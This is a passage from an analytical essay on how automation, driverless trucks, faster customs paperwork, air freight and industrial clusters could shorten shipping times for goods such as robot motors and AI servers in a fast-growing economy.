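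These results are compatible with China's records, because a few terminals can perform very well even when the average is disappointing. Much of the evidence also predates the latest AI, which may handle exceptions better. A 30% gain at a well-run terminal is plausible, but buying automated cranes does not guarantee it.

### Cranes, berths and the container yard

The time a ship needs for loading and unloading depends on how many cranes can work on it at once and how fast they are. Four cranes that each make 30 moves an hour need 42 hours for 5,000 moves. Eight such cranes need 21 hours, and eight cranes at 60 moves an hour need about 10. But the cranes can share the work evenly only if the containers are spread evenly along the ship. If a fifth of the containers are in a section where only one crane fits, that crane needs 33 hours at 30 moves an hour, however quickly the other seven finish.

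Container ships spent an average of 0.96 days at berth in major Chinese ports in December 2025, compared with 1.84 days in 11 major foreign ports, according to the Shanghai Shipping Exchange's *Average Port and Berth Dwell Time of Deep-Sea International Container Vessels*. The foreign ports could save up to 21 hours per call by matching China's average, though part of the gap may come from differences in how many containers the ships load and unload.

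Faster cranes also let a berth handle more ships, which shortens the queue. Building more berths shortens it too. Kuehne+Nagel's *Global container ports strain as performance index shows turnaround times rising* reports that the top five ports in the World Bank's 2025 index (Fuzhou, Dalian, Salalah, Mawan and Chiwan) had enough berths and cranes, well-coordinated yards and little unproductive waiting. Shanghai and Qingdao were not in the top five.

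Some advances save very little time. In January 2026, automatic vacuum pads at Qingdao secured a 366-metre container ship to the quay in under 30 seconds, according to PierNext's *Automated vacuum mooring for mega container ships*. This is safer than throwing ropes, but it saves less than an hour on a trip that takes weeks.

A container bound for Texas waits 4.5 days in the yard in Los Angeles for a train. A terminal could work all night to shorten such waits, but some people the GAO interviewed doubted that this would help, because truckers don't want to come at all hours and warehouses may be closed. Automating the terminal would therefore do little unless trucks and warehouses also ran at night.

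### Driverless trucks

Aurora Innovation, an American developer of self-driving trucks, started driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston on 1 May 2025. It soon added night service, and its three trucks had covered more than 20,000 driverless miles when the law firm Husch Blackwell described the expansion. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the total had passed 250,000 miles by January 2026, with no collisions attributed to Aurora's system.

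Removing the driver can save about 10.5 hours on the roughly 1,000-mile route from Fort Worth to Phoenix. Aurora's trucks take about 15 hours. According to TechSpot, American rules limit a driver to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period, with a 30-minute break after eight hours and then 10 hours of rest. A driver working alone would therefore need about 25.5 hours, including the break and the rest.

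That is a saving of about 41%. CDLLife's *Aurora says 1,000 mile driverless lane ‘extends well beyond current hours-of-service limitations’* quotes Aurora as saying its system can cut transit times "nearly in half", which is slightly more. The saving depends on who is in the cab, because a safety driver who may have to take over must obey the rest rules, while a passive observer doesn't count as a driver, according to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*.

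A driverless truck would take about 21 hours to cover the roughly 1,400 miles from Los Angeles to a factory in Texas. A single driver at the same average driving speed would take about 32 hours because of rest stops. Two drivers who take turns can already come close to 21 hours, so the main advantage of driverless trucks is that they could make non-stop trips cheap enough for ordinary freight. More shippers could then avoid trains and rail yards, which would save days, compared with the 11 hours saved by removing rest stops.

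Driverless freight is still tiny. Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 driverless miles by June, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026), about as far as four or five ordinary long-haul trucks travel in a year. One carrier has agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system. Aurora's manufacturing partner, Roush, aims to produce them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that Kodiak, a competitor, also planned to start driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026. In September, Kodiak said its safety case, the structured argument that its trucks are safe enough, was 93% complete.

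### Faster paperwork

American importers already file cargo data in advance, and software compares it with past shipments while the ship is still at sea. The software flags suspicious containers, and officers can clear the rest before the ship docks.

A single window lets a trader submit each piece of information once, through one website that passes it to every agency that needs it. Port community systems share data among carriers, terminals, truckers and officials. UNCTAD reports several results from both kinds of system.

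| Country | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Time to get an import licence | About 5 days | 3 hours |
| Djibouti | Terminal operator's turnaround time | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| India | Ship's time in a major port | 94 hours | 48 hours |

Djibouti's system also cut clearance time by four to five hours per consignment. The Indian result is the hardest to attribute to software, because it covers ten years in which the ports also increased their cargo-handling capacity by 87%. UNCTAD cautions that its data can't show that digital systems cause better port performance. Morocco's result is more convincing because paper handling was itself part of the five days, and the new system connects over 42 agencies that issue permits.

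Many countries could still make such gains. International rules have required single windows for ship paperwork since January 2024, but only 42 countries had reported on their progress by June 2025. In the least developed countries, the implementation rate for trade single windows is 37.8%.

Under trusted-trader schemes, a company lets customs officials examine its records and security. In return, they inspect fewer of its containers and usually move the ones they do inspect to the front of the queue. Where inspections are already rare, this shortens the average trip only slightly. Factories gain more from having fewer unexpected week-long delays, because they then need less buffer stock.

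### Delays that governments choose

Software can remove the time officials spend receiving, copying and checking documents, but it can't make a government approve a shipment it wants to delay or refuse. An AI system could read an application for a Chinese magnet licence in minutes, but the commerce ministry could still take its full 45 working days. The delay gives the ministry time to decide who should get the magnets, and may be useful in trade negotiations.

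Many delays come partly from policy and partly from administration. Algeria's currency rules are a policy choice, but its banks could probably check most imports against them automatically. Rest limits for truck drivers are also a policy, and the good safety reason for them doesn't apply to driverless trucks. Some American labour agreements reserve certain port jobs for union members, according to the GAO, so a terminal may need a new agreement before it can automate them.

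This distinction matters for growth estimates because Binder assumes that AI removes all regulatory and administrative time. That seems reasonable for routine paperwork, but for export controls it assumes that governments will choose to cooperate. They may have more reason to restrict exports if the goods are machines that could rapidly expand a rival's industry.

### The fastest trip by land and sea

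The next table gives a shorter time for each step of the trip from Hefei to Texas. The crossing time is realistic because Matson, an American carrier, has for years sold a 10- or 11-day service from Shanghai to Long Beach.

| Step | Days now | Best case | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, export declaration, wait for a truck | 3 | 0.5 | Papers filed early, truck waiting |
| Truck to Shanghai | 1 | 0.3 | Non-stop driving |
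| Wait at the port, and other Asian calls | 11 | 1 | Well-timed departure, direct to Los Angeles |
| Pacific crossing | 15 | 10 | 24 knots |
| Wait for a berth and unloading | 3 | 1 | Free berth, Chinese unloading speed |
| Terminal, including customs | 4.5 | 0.5 | Clearance at sea, truck waiting |
| Trip to the Texas factory | 6 | 0.9 | Driverless truck instead of train |
| Total | about 44 | about 14 | |

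The best case is about three times as fast as today, at the top of Binder's range of 1.3 to 3. Most of the improvement comes from less waiting. Raising the ship's speed from 16 to 24 knots, with no other changes, would shorten the trip only from 44 days to about 39. If the ship stayed at 16 knots and everything else improved, the trip would take 19 days, 2.3 times as fast as today.

A regular service would probably be slower than the best case. If a factory makes motors every day but ships them once a week, the average motor waits three and a half days for the next departure. Adding that wait, an extra half-day for unloading and an extra day at the terminal to the best case gives about 18 days at 24 knots and 23 days at 16 knots. That is roughly twice as fast as today, near the middle of Binder's range.

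More frequent departures would shorten the wait but might require smaller ships, which use more fuel per container. A rapidly growing economy could avoid this trade-off if it shipped enough freight to fill a large ship every day.

### More freight needs more ships and berths

These times also depend on having spare ships and berths, which might be scarce during rapid growth. New ships join the fleet about three years after carriers order them. In The Loadstar's *Carriers keep the price pressure on*, a Drewry analyst explains that carriers ordered only 1.5 million TEU of capacity in 2023, so shipyards would deliver fewer ships in 2026. The analyst estimated that the active fleet grew by 11% in 2024 and 7% in 2025, and expected it to grow by about 3% in 2026. If ocean freight doubled every year, the fleet would have to grow by 100% a year.

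Existing ships could carry more by going faster. A round trip between Shanghai and Los Angeles takes about 41 days at the current average speed, assuming 10 days in port. At 24 knots it would take 30 days, so the same fleet could carry about 38% more. But carriers could make this gain only once, and freight that doubles every year grows by 38% in under six months.

Ports would fill up just as quickly. In the earlier ten-berth example, 38% more ships made the average wait about 15 times as long. Shanghai took three years to build the automated terminal at Yangshan. If freight doubled every year, a terminal that took that long to build would have to be designed for eight times the freight the port handled when construction started.

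Robots could build ships and berths faster, and automated terminals could handle more cargo at each berth. Port planners could also build ahead of demand if they trusted the forecast, but this would tie up steel, cranes and construction robots in berths that were partly empty at first. Without that spare capacity, queues could cancel much of the time saved by faster ships and paperwork.

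## When is air freight worth its cost?

A plane could deliver the motors from Hefei to Texas in about five days instead of 44, for roughly 13 times the price per kilogram. At today's interest rates, flying saves enough in financing costs to justify that price only for goods worth more than about $1,250 per kilogram, such as chips and AI servers. Faster growth would make it worthwhile to fly robots, motors and eventually machine tools, but there would not be nearly enough planes.

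### Five days from factory to factory

The flight takes less than a day, even with a fuel stop in Alaska. The other steps take most of the time, as they do at sea. The times below are estimates for ordinary air freight when space is easy to find.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Packing, export declaration, wait for a truck | 1 |
| Truck to the Shanghai airport | 0.3 |
| Security screening, loading onto pallets, wait for a flight | 1.5 |
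| Flight to Texas, including the fuel stop | 0.8 |
| Unloading and customs | 1 |
| Truck to the factory | 0.4 |
| Total | 5 |

Express couriers can deliver small packages in two or three days because they run their own planes, trucks and sorting centres on one timetable. A supersonic freighter would save only about ten hours. When space is scarce, cargo may wait several more days for a flight, so the calculations below assume that flying saves 35 days rather than 39.

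### The price per kilogram

In mid-November 2026, container rates from China to the United States were in the low $6,000s and low $7,000s, according to Freight Right's *Freight Market Update & Analysis* (2026). These are presumably the rates for 40-foot containers to the West and East Coasts. At $6,200, shipping a container with 12 tonnes of motors costs about $0.50 per kilogram.

Air freight cost an average of $2.50 per kilogram worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Global Outlook for Air Transport* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. But the average shipment travels only about 4,000 km, and Shanghai is about 10,400 km from Los Angeles. IATA expects airlines to earn 56.8 cents for each tonne they carry one kilometre in 2026, which comes to $5.90 per kilogram between those two cities.

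This is only a rough guide to the price on the route. Long flights usually cost less per kilometre, but planes leave China fuller than they return, so exporters pay for part of the flight back. IATA's June forecast also looks low. It assumed prices would rise by 6.5% over the year, but IATA's *Air Cargo Market Analysis May 2026* (2026) put them 37.9% above the previous May. A reasonable estimate for the autumn is $6.50 per kilogram, which is $6 more than shipping.

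Bulky goods cost more to fly because airlines charge for at least 167 kg per cubic metre. For a 70 kg humanoid robot in a 0.9 cubic metre crate, an airline would charge for 150 kg.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a good is worth v dollars per kilogram and flying it saves a time Δt. Flying pays when the growth lost during that time at sea, at a growth rate r, exceeds c, the extra cost per kilogram:

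v × (e^(rΔt) − 1) > c

For an ordinary firm, r is the interest rate. The table gives the lowest value density (price per kilogram) at which air freight is worth its cost if it saves 35 days.

| Growth or interest rate | Gain from 35 days | Threshold if flying costs $5 more | Threshold if flying costs $6 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 0.48% | $1,040 | $1,250 |
| Doubling every year | 6.9% | $73 | $87 |
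| Doubling every month | 122% | $4.10 | $4.90 |

Rearranging the rule gives the doubling time below which a particular good is worth flying. The next table uses rough estimates of value density and an extra cost of $6.

| Good | Value per kilogram | Flying pays if the economy doubles faster than every |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | $10,000 | 110 years |
| AI servers | $2,000 | 22 years |
| Humanoid robots | $500 | 5.6 years |
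| Robot motors | $60 | 8 months |
| Machine tools | $25 | 4 months |
| Steel | $0.70 | 11 days |
| Iron ore | $0.10 | 6 days |

At an interest rate of 5%, which corresponds to doubling every 14 years, chips and servers should go by air today and finished robots by sea. In an economy that doubles yearly, motors would go by sea, but complete joint modules, which include gears and electronics and are worth perhaps $200 per kilogram, would go by air. A supplier could therefore make air freight worthwhile by assembling more of the product before shipping.

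The rule sets too high a threshold when a cheap part delays an expensive machine. A $30,000 robot missing only a 2 kg motor sits idle until the motor arrives. At 5% interest, a 35-day wait costs $144, while flying the motor costs only $12 extra. An idle production line would cost even more.

A factory can also fly in only its first deliveries. The robot factory in the earlier example uses 100 motors a day. If each weighs 2 kg, flying in 35 days' supply (seven tonnes) costs an extra $42,000 and lets the factory start work while the first ship is still at sea. If demand is steady, all later motors can come by ship. Air freight is a cheap way to shorten the wait for a new product, even if flying in parts every day would never be worth the cost.

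### Goods worth $100 per kilogram already fly

IATA estimates that airlines carried 71.5 million tonnes of freight in 2025. Trade by sea totalled 12,720 million tons in 2024, according to UNCTAD figures reproduced in IIMS's *Review of Maritime Transport 2025 Report published by UNCTAD*. That is about 186 times what planes carried in 2024.

In a sample of 42 countries with 37% of world trade, air freight accounted for 0.8% of trade by weight and 29.5% by value in 2025, according to IATA's *Air Cargo, Trade, and Economic Growth in 2025*. Ships carried 87.1% by weight and 44.4% by value. The average kilogram sent by air was therefore worth about 72 times as much as the average kilogram sent by sea.

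If the sample is typical, planes carry more than $7 trillion worth of goods a year, with an average value of roughly $100 per kilogram. This is far below the threshold of $1,250, but the goods vary widely in value. Over 99% of trade in memory chips goes by air, as do about 82% of fresh-cut roses. Roses wilt, but firms also pay to fly many goods that don't spoil and are worth less than $1,250 per kilogram. Interest must be only a small part of what delay costs those firms.

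### What a day is worth to importers

The economist David Hummels estimated the full cost of delay from firms' choices between air and sea freight. An importer who pays an extra 16% of a good's value to save 20 days must value each day at 0.8% or more of the good's value, while one who declines must value it at less. With enough such choices, a researcher can estimate the typical value of a day without surveying importers.

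American import records give the value of each product that arrives by air and by sea, and the freight charges for both. Ships' timetables give the days at sea. For example, ships from Shanghai take 13 days longer to reach New York than Los Angeles, while flights to the two cities differ by only a few hours. If New York importers fly in a larger share of the same Chinese product than Los Angeles importers do, at a similar price, the longer voyage is a likely reason.

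In simplified form, the method fits an equation like this one:

ln(value by air ÷ value by sea) = constant + b × (days at sea) − k × (extra cost of flying, as % of value)

The value of saving a day in transit is b/k, where b is the percentage by which an extra day at sea raises the ratio of air to sea imports, and k is the percentage by which each percentage point of extra cost for air freight lowers it. If b is 4% and k is 5%, a day is worth 0.8% of the good's value.

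Hummels (2000) found that figure for manufactured goods in *Time as a Trade Barrier*. A 2013 paper with the same title, by Hummels and Georg Schaur, estimated that each day in transit costs 0.6 to 2.1% of a good's value and found that parts and components are the most sensitive to time.

Both estimates, 0.6% and 2.1% a day, are more than 40 times the rate of interest, which is about 0.014% a day at 5% a year. Growth alone would make a day worth 0.6% only if the economy doubled every 116 days, and 2.1% only if it doubled every 33 days. In an economy that doubles once a year, a day of growth is worth 0.19%, well below what a day of delay already costs importers of time-sensitive goods.

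Much of the difference probably comes from uncertainty. A shop that orders six weeks ahead may end up with too many coats or too few, and a factory may need a part nobody expected to break. A firm that flies its goods can decide later what to order and needs a smaller buffer stock.

If each day saved is worth 0.6 to 2.1% of a product's value, saving 35 days would justify paying the extra $6 per kilogram for air freight on anything worth more than about $8 to $29 per kilogram. By that measure, most machine tools, cars and motors could be worth flying, yet nearly all of them go by sea. IATA found that about 60% of products never or rarely travel by air, and that even for laptops, only about 60% by value are flown.

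The daily value of 0.6 to 2.1% can't apply to every shipment, so it would be a mistake to add all of it to the growth cost. It comes from products that importers buy both by air and by sea, which are not typical of all trade, and the first week saved may be worth more than the fifth. A factory with steady orders and full buffer stocks gains little from faster delivery. The estimates also come from decades when people did the forecasting, and automated factories that share their plans might have fewer surprises.

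*Trading on Time* (Djankov, Freund and Pham, 2010) estimates that each extra day a cargo takes to get from the factory gate to the ship reduces trade by more than 1%, as much as moving the exporting country 70 km further from its customers. The paper uses data on this time for a standard cargo in 98 countries. It compares exporters with one another to remove other influences, using a gravity equation, which predicts trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them. An earlier draft, covering 126 countries, found an effect of at least 1%.

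In 2006 it took 116 days to get an export container from Bangui, in the Central African Republic, onto a ship, compared with 20 days in China, according to IFC's *Each day of delay reduces a country’s export volumes by 1 percent* (2006). Countries with such long delays often also have bad roads and weak institutions, so it is hard to isolate the effect of time alone on exports.

A delay that cuts trade by 1% reduces a good's value by less than 1% if buyers respond strongly to price. If they purchase 5% less when the price rises by 1%, the delay acts like a price increase of only 0.2%. That is lower than Hummels's estimate and close to the growth cost of a day in an economy that doubles yearly. In both studies, delay costs more than interest, but the true cost for machines and parts could be from about 0.2% to 2% of their value a day.

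### How much the world's planes could carry

In an economy that doubles every month, air freight would be worth its cost for goods valued above $4.90 per kilogram, which includes most machinery, electronics and clothing. America's record container imports in October 2026 weighed 24 million tonnes, assuming about nine tonnes per TEU. That is four times what all the world's airlines carry in an average month.

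A tenth of that is 29 million tonnes a year. A large freighter carries about 100 tonnes and needs about a day and a half for a round trip across the Pacific, so it can bring roughly 24,000 tonnes a year to the United States. Flying the 29 million tonnes would take about 1,200 such planes if all the cargo came from East Asia. The world has perhaps 2,400 freighters of every size, of which fewer than a thousand are large enough for this work, and manufacturers build only a few dozen new ones a year.

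Some capacity could come from better use of existing planes. Airlines filled 45.7% of their available cargo capacity (the cargo load factor) in 2025, according to IATA. The figure reached 56.1% in 2021, when space was very scarce, and returning to that level might let airlines carry about 23% more without adding flights. They can't fill close to 100%, because trade is heavier in one direction than the other and bulky cargo fills a plane before the plane reaches its weight limit.

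Airlines can also take passenger planes out of normal service and fill them with freight. Planes used this way carried 16% of air cargo in 2021. But ordinary passenger flights were already carrying 40% of air cargo in their holds in early 2026, and airlines schedule those flights to suit travellers.

Converting old airliners into freighters is another option, but a slow one, because new planes are late and airlines are keeping their old ones longer. IATA (2026) reported a backlog of 18,100 aircraft of all kinds in May, equal to more than half the active fleet and over a decade's production at recent rates.

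Fuel would be a smaller problem at first. A loaded freighter burns about 100 tonnes of fuel crossing the Pacific and perhaps 75 on the lighter trip back. Carrying 29 million tonnes of cargo would take about 51 million tonnes of fuel, 16% of the roughly 315 million that all airlines burn in a year. A container ship at 16 knots burns about 15 grams of fuel per kilogram of cargo on the same crossing, around a seventieth of the plane's outbound rate. Flying everything that ships now carry would take about 40 times the jet fuel airlines use today, even if planes burned one kilogram of fuel per kilogram of cargo and made no return flights.

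### Faster growth makes planes expensive too

Robots might eventually build planes much faster, but a plane uses resources that could have built something else. Suppose a freighter costs $200 million and carries 24,000 tonnes a year. At a financing cost of 10% a year, the capital adds about $0.80 per kilogram to the cost of shipping. In an economy that doubles every year, the $200 million has to earn 69% a year to match other investments, which adds $5.80 per kilogram. If the economy doubles every month, the required return is 832% a year, which adds $69 per kilogram.

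This changes the break-even rule considerably. The extra cost of flying is no longer $6 but about $11 with yearly doubling and $74 with monthly doubling. (Ships also become more expensive to own, but this adds little per kilogram because each one carries so much.) The thresholds are then:

| Doubling time | Threshold at today's prices | Threshold including the plane's higher capital cost |
|---|---|---|
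| 1 year | $87 | about $160 |
| 1 month | $4.90 | about $60 |

In an economy that doubles monthly, motors at $60 per kilogram would be barely worth flying, and machine tools would still go by ship. Cheaper planes would lower the thresholds again. If robots could build a freighter for $20 million, the threshold with monthly doubling would be about $10 per kilogram. This calculation leaves out the extra capital cost of refineries and airports, which would raise the threshold.

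### How higher prices ration space

If industry doubles every year, saving 35 days is worth 6.9% of a good's value. A buyer would therefore pay up to $690 extra per kilogram to fly chips, $137 for servers, $34 for robots and $4 for motors. If flying costs $6 more per kilogram than shipping by sea, motors go by sea and the rest fly. Until there are enough planes to carry all of that cargo, the extra price rises towards $34 and some robots move to ships. Servers would move only if it rose above $137.

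A shortage of planes mainly delays the goods for which waiting costs least per kilogram. A robot maker could adapt by flying the electronics and gears and sending the frames by sea five weeks earlier.

During the pandemic, air freight supply was slow to respond to higher prices. From 2019 to 2022 the average price in IATA's data more than doubled, from 39.6 to 82.6 cents per tonne-kilometre, while freight fell from 62.7 million to 60.9 million tonnes, partly because airlines had grounded passenger planes. IATA expected a similar pattern in 2026, with most of the adjustment in prices rather than volume.

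### AI servers in 2025 and 2026

AI servers are the clearest current example of buyers paying for speed. A rack of servers might cost $4 million and weigh two tonnes when packed. Flying it instead of sending it by sea costs about $12,000 more and saves $19,000 in interest. Servers also go out of date, and if they last three years, 35 days at sea use up 3.2% of their life, worth $128,000. If a data centre is ready except for its servers, its buildings and power equipment also sit idle until they arrive.

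Airlines carried 1.4 million tonnes of data-centre parts worldwide in 2025, about 40% more than in 2024, according to figures from the consultancy Aevean cited in Huxiu's *从电商包裹到高科技货物，全球空运的增长引擎变了* (2026). This was about 2% of all air freight. IATA puts AI-related goods at 7% of air trade by weight and 53.5% by value, but its category is broader than Aevean's and its sample covers fewer countries. IATA also found that 56% of trade in servers went by air.

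American imports of data-centre cargo by air grew especially fast, from 29,000 tonnes in January 2026 to 107,000 in July, according to Aevean. The July volume would fill about 35 large freighters a day. At a day and a half per round trip, carrying it would require more than 50 planes. The weight of servers alone was 255% higher in the first half of the year than a year earlier.

From January to July, this cargo doubled about every three months. If it continued at that rate, it would match all of today's air freight by early 2028. But January may have been unusually slow, and the yearly increase in servers corresponds to doubling every six and a half months. The expansion was possible because AI equipment started from such a small share of the total.

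Airlines also had space that other customers had stopped using. The United States had ended duty-free entry for cheap parcels, and Huxiu reports that American air imports of e-commerce goods fell by 23% in the first seven months of 2026, while those of high-tech goods rose by 55%. The tariff change would have removed many of those parcels even if nobody had been buying servers, so the shift is weaker evidence than it appears of the rationing described above, in which servers at $2,000 per kilogram replace parcels worth far less.

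IATA's June outlook still said that Asia–North America's share of traffic had fallen to a historically low level, but the route recovered quickly. IATA (2026) reported that traffic on the route was 14.7% higher in June than a year earlier, while worldwide air cargo traffic had grown by 8.5% and worldwide capacity by only 4.4%. By October, *Asia to North America* (John, 2026) was calling the route the industry's hottest lane.

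The war in Iran makes it difficult to say how much AI equipment raised air freight prices, because the war reduced capacity and also made fuel more expensive. Middle Eastern airlines provide about 13% of the world's cargo capacity. IATA expected jet fuel to average $152 a barrel in 2026, up from $90. On a round trip across the Pacific, the increase adds about $0.85 per kilogram of cargo, or perhaps 15% of the price. Prices in May were up by 38%, so fuel probably explains less than half of the rise. The rest reflects lost capacity and stronger demand, and none of these sources separates the two.

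Air freight rates continued to rise in November even as traffic weakened. The STAT Trade Times' *Global air cargo traffic falls 2% as rates continue to increase* (2026) reported higher rates from most regions and weaker Asian exports to Europe and the United States. Three days later, The STAT Trade Times' *AI shipments challenge festive-season air cargo capacity* (2026) reported that servers, chips and data-centre equipment were putting pressure on routes across the Pacific. Freight companies profited from the tight market, with Kuehne+Nagel's operating profit from air freight rising 84% in the third quarter, to 169 million Swiss francs.

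The shortage is worse for complete server racks because of their size. Emirates, which launched a service for AI equipment on 3 November, says a loaded rack can weigh over 3.5 tonnes and stand more than two metres tall. Passenger planes can only hold cargo up to about 1.6 metres high, so these racks need freighters. EngineerIT (2026) reported that freighters gained market share in July as cargo in passenger planes declined, and that IATA thought this might reflect larger or specialist shipments.

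Huxiu reports that data centre operators replace whole racks every 18 months to three years, and that replacing only the processor modules would need much less air freight. The metal frames, cooling equipment and power supplies could stay in the data centre until they wore out, and their replacements could come by sea.

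## How much transit do industrial clusters remove?

A motor from Hefei takes about 44 days to reach a robot factory in Texas but only about a day to reach one in Shanghai. An industrial cluster, a region where many suppliers and users in the same industry are close together, can remove almost all the freight time between its members. It reduces freight time much less for materials from outside the region, and most published figures for clusters leave those materials out.

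### What a two-hour trip changes

The robot factory in the earlier examples uses 100 motors a day, which arrive over a 40-day ocean route. Suppose a motor maker opens a plant two hours away by truck and delivers 25 motors every six hours instead of 700 once a week. It still needs 35 days to fill an order, but its trips vary by only about a tenth of a day. With the same buffer formula as before, the average stocks are:

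| Motors | 40-day ocean route | Two-hour truck trip |
|---|---|---|
| In transit | 4,000 | 8 |
| Waiting for use between deliveries | 350 | 13 |
| Buffer stock | 1,745 | 195 |
| Total | 6,095 | 216 |

The buffer shrinks by almost 90% even though the motors take just as long to make, because trucks on a short route are rarely days late.

Small deliveries make sense only if each one is cheap. In the standard formula, the cheapest order size is proportional to the square root of the fixed cost per delivery. If that cost falls from $6,000 for a container to $60 for a local truck run, the cheapest order size is a tenth as large.

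Dividing the total stock by daily use gives the time between a motor leaving its maker and going into a robot, which is 61 days by sea and about two by truck. Some faults show up only when the robot moves. By then, a supplier shipping by sea has made about 6,100 more motors that may have the same fault, compared with about 220 for a supplier in the cluster. Clusters also speed up design changes. Five successive prototypes would spend a total of 220 days travelling from Hefei to Texas, compared with ten hours on local trucks.

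### Separating freight time from the other benefits

Firms in a cluster also share skilled workers, specialised suppliers and ideas. The chip maker TSMC describes its growing cluster in Arizona as a "hub of expertise and resources" and doesn't mention delivery times. These benefits matter less to an automated economy, which could copy an AI engineer to any factory in the world but would still have to ship motors. So it helps to know how much of a cluster's advantage comes from freight.

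Saugato Datta's *The Impact of Improved Highways on Indian Firms* (2012) comes close to isolating the effect of delivery. India upgraded the highways between its four largest cities, and Datta compared firms in cities along the route with firms elsewhere, before and after the upgrade. The firms stayed where they were, so their access to skilled workers changed little. Firms along the upgraded highways cut their stocks of inputs by six to 12 days' worth of production.

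In 2004, a high-speed rail line opened on the Japanese island of Kyushu. It carried passengers but no freight, so people could travel faster while goods took as long as before. *Production Networks, Geography, and Firm Performance* (Bernard, Moxnes and Saito, 2019) found that firms near the new stations gained suppliers and performed better. Some of the advantage of being close to suppliers therefore comes from meeting and choosing them, and faster trucks would not provide that part.

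In *What Causes Industry Agglomeration?*, Ellison, Glaeser and Kerr (2010) found that trade in goods, shared workers and shared ideas all help explain why certain industries across American manufacturing locate near each other, and that trade in goods is particularly important. But their measure can't separate the time saved on deliveries from the money saved on freight.

### Ford's River Rouge

The best-known claim about a cluster's speed concerns Henry Ford's site on the River Rouge near Detroit, which combined docks, blast furnaces, a foundry and engine assembly in the 1920s. Ford's *Today and Tomorrow* (1926) gives a production cycle of about 81 hours "from the mine to the finished machine in the freight car", compared with an earlier record of 14 days.

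In Ford's example, an ore boat takes 48 hours from Marquette, on Lake Superior, and docks at 8 am on Monday. By noon on Tuesday the foundry has cast the iron. Machining takes 55 minutes, and the engine is finished and tested by 3 pm. If the engine goes to the Detroit assembly line, the car is complete by 5 pm, 81 hours after the boat left Marquette. Even here, freight takes 59% of the time.

The 81 hours leave out a good deal. They appear to start at the dock in Marquette, so they exclude mining and the train from the mine. They also fit only cars assembled around Detroit. Ford sent parts to 31 assembly plants across the country, and the average trip took 6.16 days. (In the example, the engine reaches its branch in 17 hours.)

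Ice also closed the lakes for roughly four months each winter. If the furnaces ran steadily and all their ore arrived in the other eight months, the average tonne waited about two months in storage. Ford's second figure, an average cycle of at most five days, includes storage. The average can be that short only if cheap materials are given little weight. If ore made up 2% of a car's value, two months of waiting would add just over a day to the value-weighted delay.

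Ford's inventory is a better test, because it gives the average delay directly. The company held about $50 million of materials and finished goods and made up to 8,000 cars a day. If each car was worth about $400, the stock equalled 16 days of output. This agrees with the book's figures of just under ten days of stock in the average department and six days of parts in transit to the branches, which add up to about 16 days. Ford also estimated that 1921 methods would have required about $170 million of stock, or 53 days. The average delay was therefore several times longer than the famous figure, but it had fallen by about 70%.

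The Rouge doesn't account for the whole reduction, because Ford had also bought a railway and begun shipping parts instead of complete cars. Ford also didn't think most factories should copy the Rouge. Ford wrote that the plant paid because it handled heavy raw materials, and that a small plant making one part was usually cheaper.

The title of The Henry Ford's *Ford Rouge Plant Pictorial Flow Chart*, a company diagram from 1940, gives an even shorter time of 28 hours for a complete car. This is close to the 33 hours between the boat's arrival and the finished car in the 1926 example, so it probably leaves out the lake crossing. The chart's materials include rubber, most of which then came to the United States from Southeast Asia.

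### Cars and robots in China's river deltas

China's newer clusters apply the same idea across a region. In the Yangtze River Delta, the robot maker AgiBot is in Shanghai, its competitor Unitree is in Hangzhou, and Leaderdrive, which makes the compact gears in robot joints (reducers), is in Suzhou. These cities are all within about 180 km of each other by road, or three hours by truck. Chinese state media say that an electric car plant in the region can get all the parts it needs from within a four-hour drive, with software and chips from Shanghai, batteries from Changzhou and die-cast bodies from Ningbo. The claim is promotional but plausible for the final parts.

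The Pearl River Delta is even more compact. BYD, which makes its own batteries and motors, and UBTech, which makes humanoid robots, are both in Shenzhen. XPeng, which makes electric cars and is developing humanoids, is 140 km away in Guangzhou.

Denain and Rivière (2026) argue in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that Chinese reducer makers improve their products far faster than Japanese competitors because they are in the same clusters as their suppliers and customers. The paper doesn't measure delivery times, and the Chinese firms also accept lower profits and invest heavily, so freight could explain only part of the difference.

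Reducers are also the part most likely to limit production. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40, and Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. A robot maker in Hangzhou that can't get enough from Suzhou has to order from Japan. Goods from Japan might take ten days door to door, including two or three at sea. Other inputs come from much further away. Some of the best roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, are Swiss or Swedish. Many robots use computers built around Nvidia chips from Taiwan or South Korea, and much of the lithium in their batteries comes from Australian mines.

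A cluster also can't shorten the trip to a distant customer. Robots sent to work in Texas still have to cross the Pacific, which delays their full value. The Chinese clusters therefore save the most time if the robots stay to build more factories nearby.

### Tesla's suppliers in Shanghai

Tesla's Shanghai factory opened before most of its suppliers were local. When it delivered its first cars at the end of 2019, about 30% of the parts came from China. Song Gang, the manufacturing director, expected 100% by the end of 2020. Tesla missed that target, but by 2022 it reported a share of over 95%.

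Suppose imported parts take 40 days to arrive and Chinese parts take one. At a local share of 30%, the average part spends about 28 days in transit. At 95%, it spends about three. On these assumptions, Tesla cut average transit time by about 90% in under three years, while the factory was already producing cars.

The three-day figure is optimistic. It is unclear from Tesla's percentage whether the company counts parts by value or by number, and "local" means from anywhere in China. Early battery cells came from LG's plant in Nanjing, about 350 km away, and from CATL in Ningde, roughly twice as far. CATL later built a plant in the same district of Shanghai as Tesla.

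The percentage doesn't count materials that local suppliers import. A Chinese battery counts as local even if its lithium, nickel and cobalt were shipped across an ocean. If imported materials make up a fifth of the value of local parts and also take 40 days to arrive, they add 7.6 days to the average, making it 10.5 days instead of three. The real reduction since 2019 would then be smaller than 90%.

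### Chemical plants joined by pipes

A chemical complex can eliminate trucking between its plants. BASF's site at Ludwigshafen, on the Rhine, has about 200 production plants on ten square kilometres, connected by around 2,850 km of pipes. A steam cracker breaks naphtha, a liquid made from oil, into ethylene and other basic chemicals. Pipes carry these to plants that turn them into ingredients for plastics, detergents and coatings.

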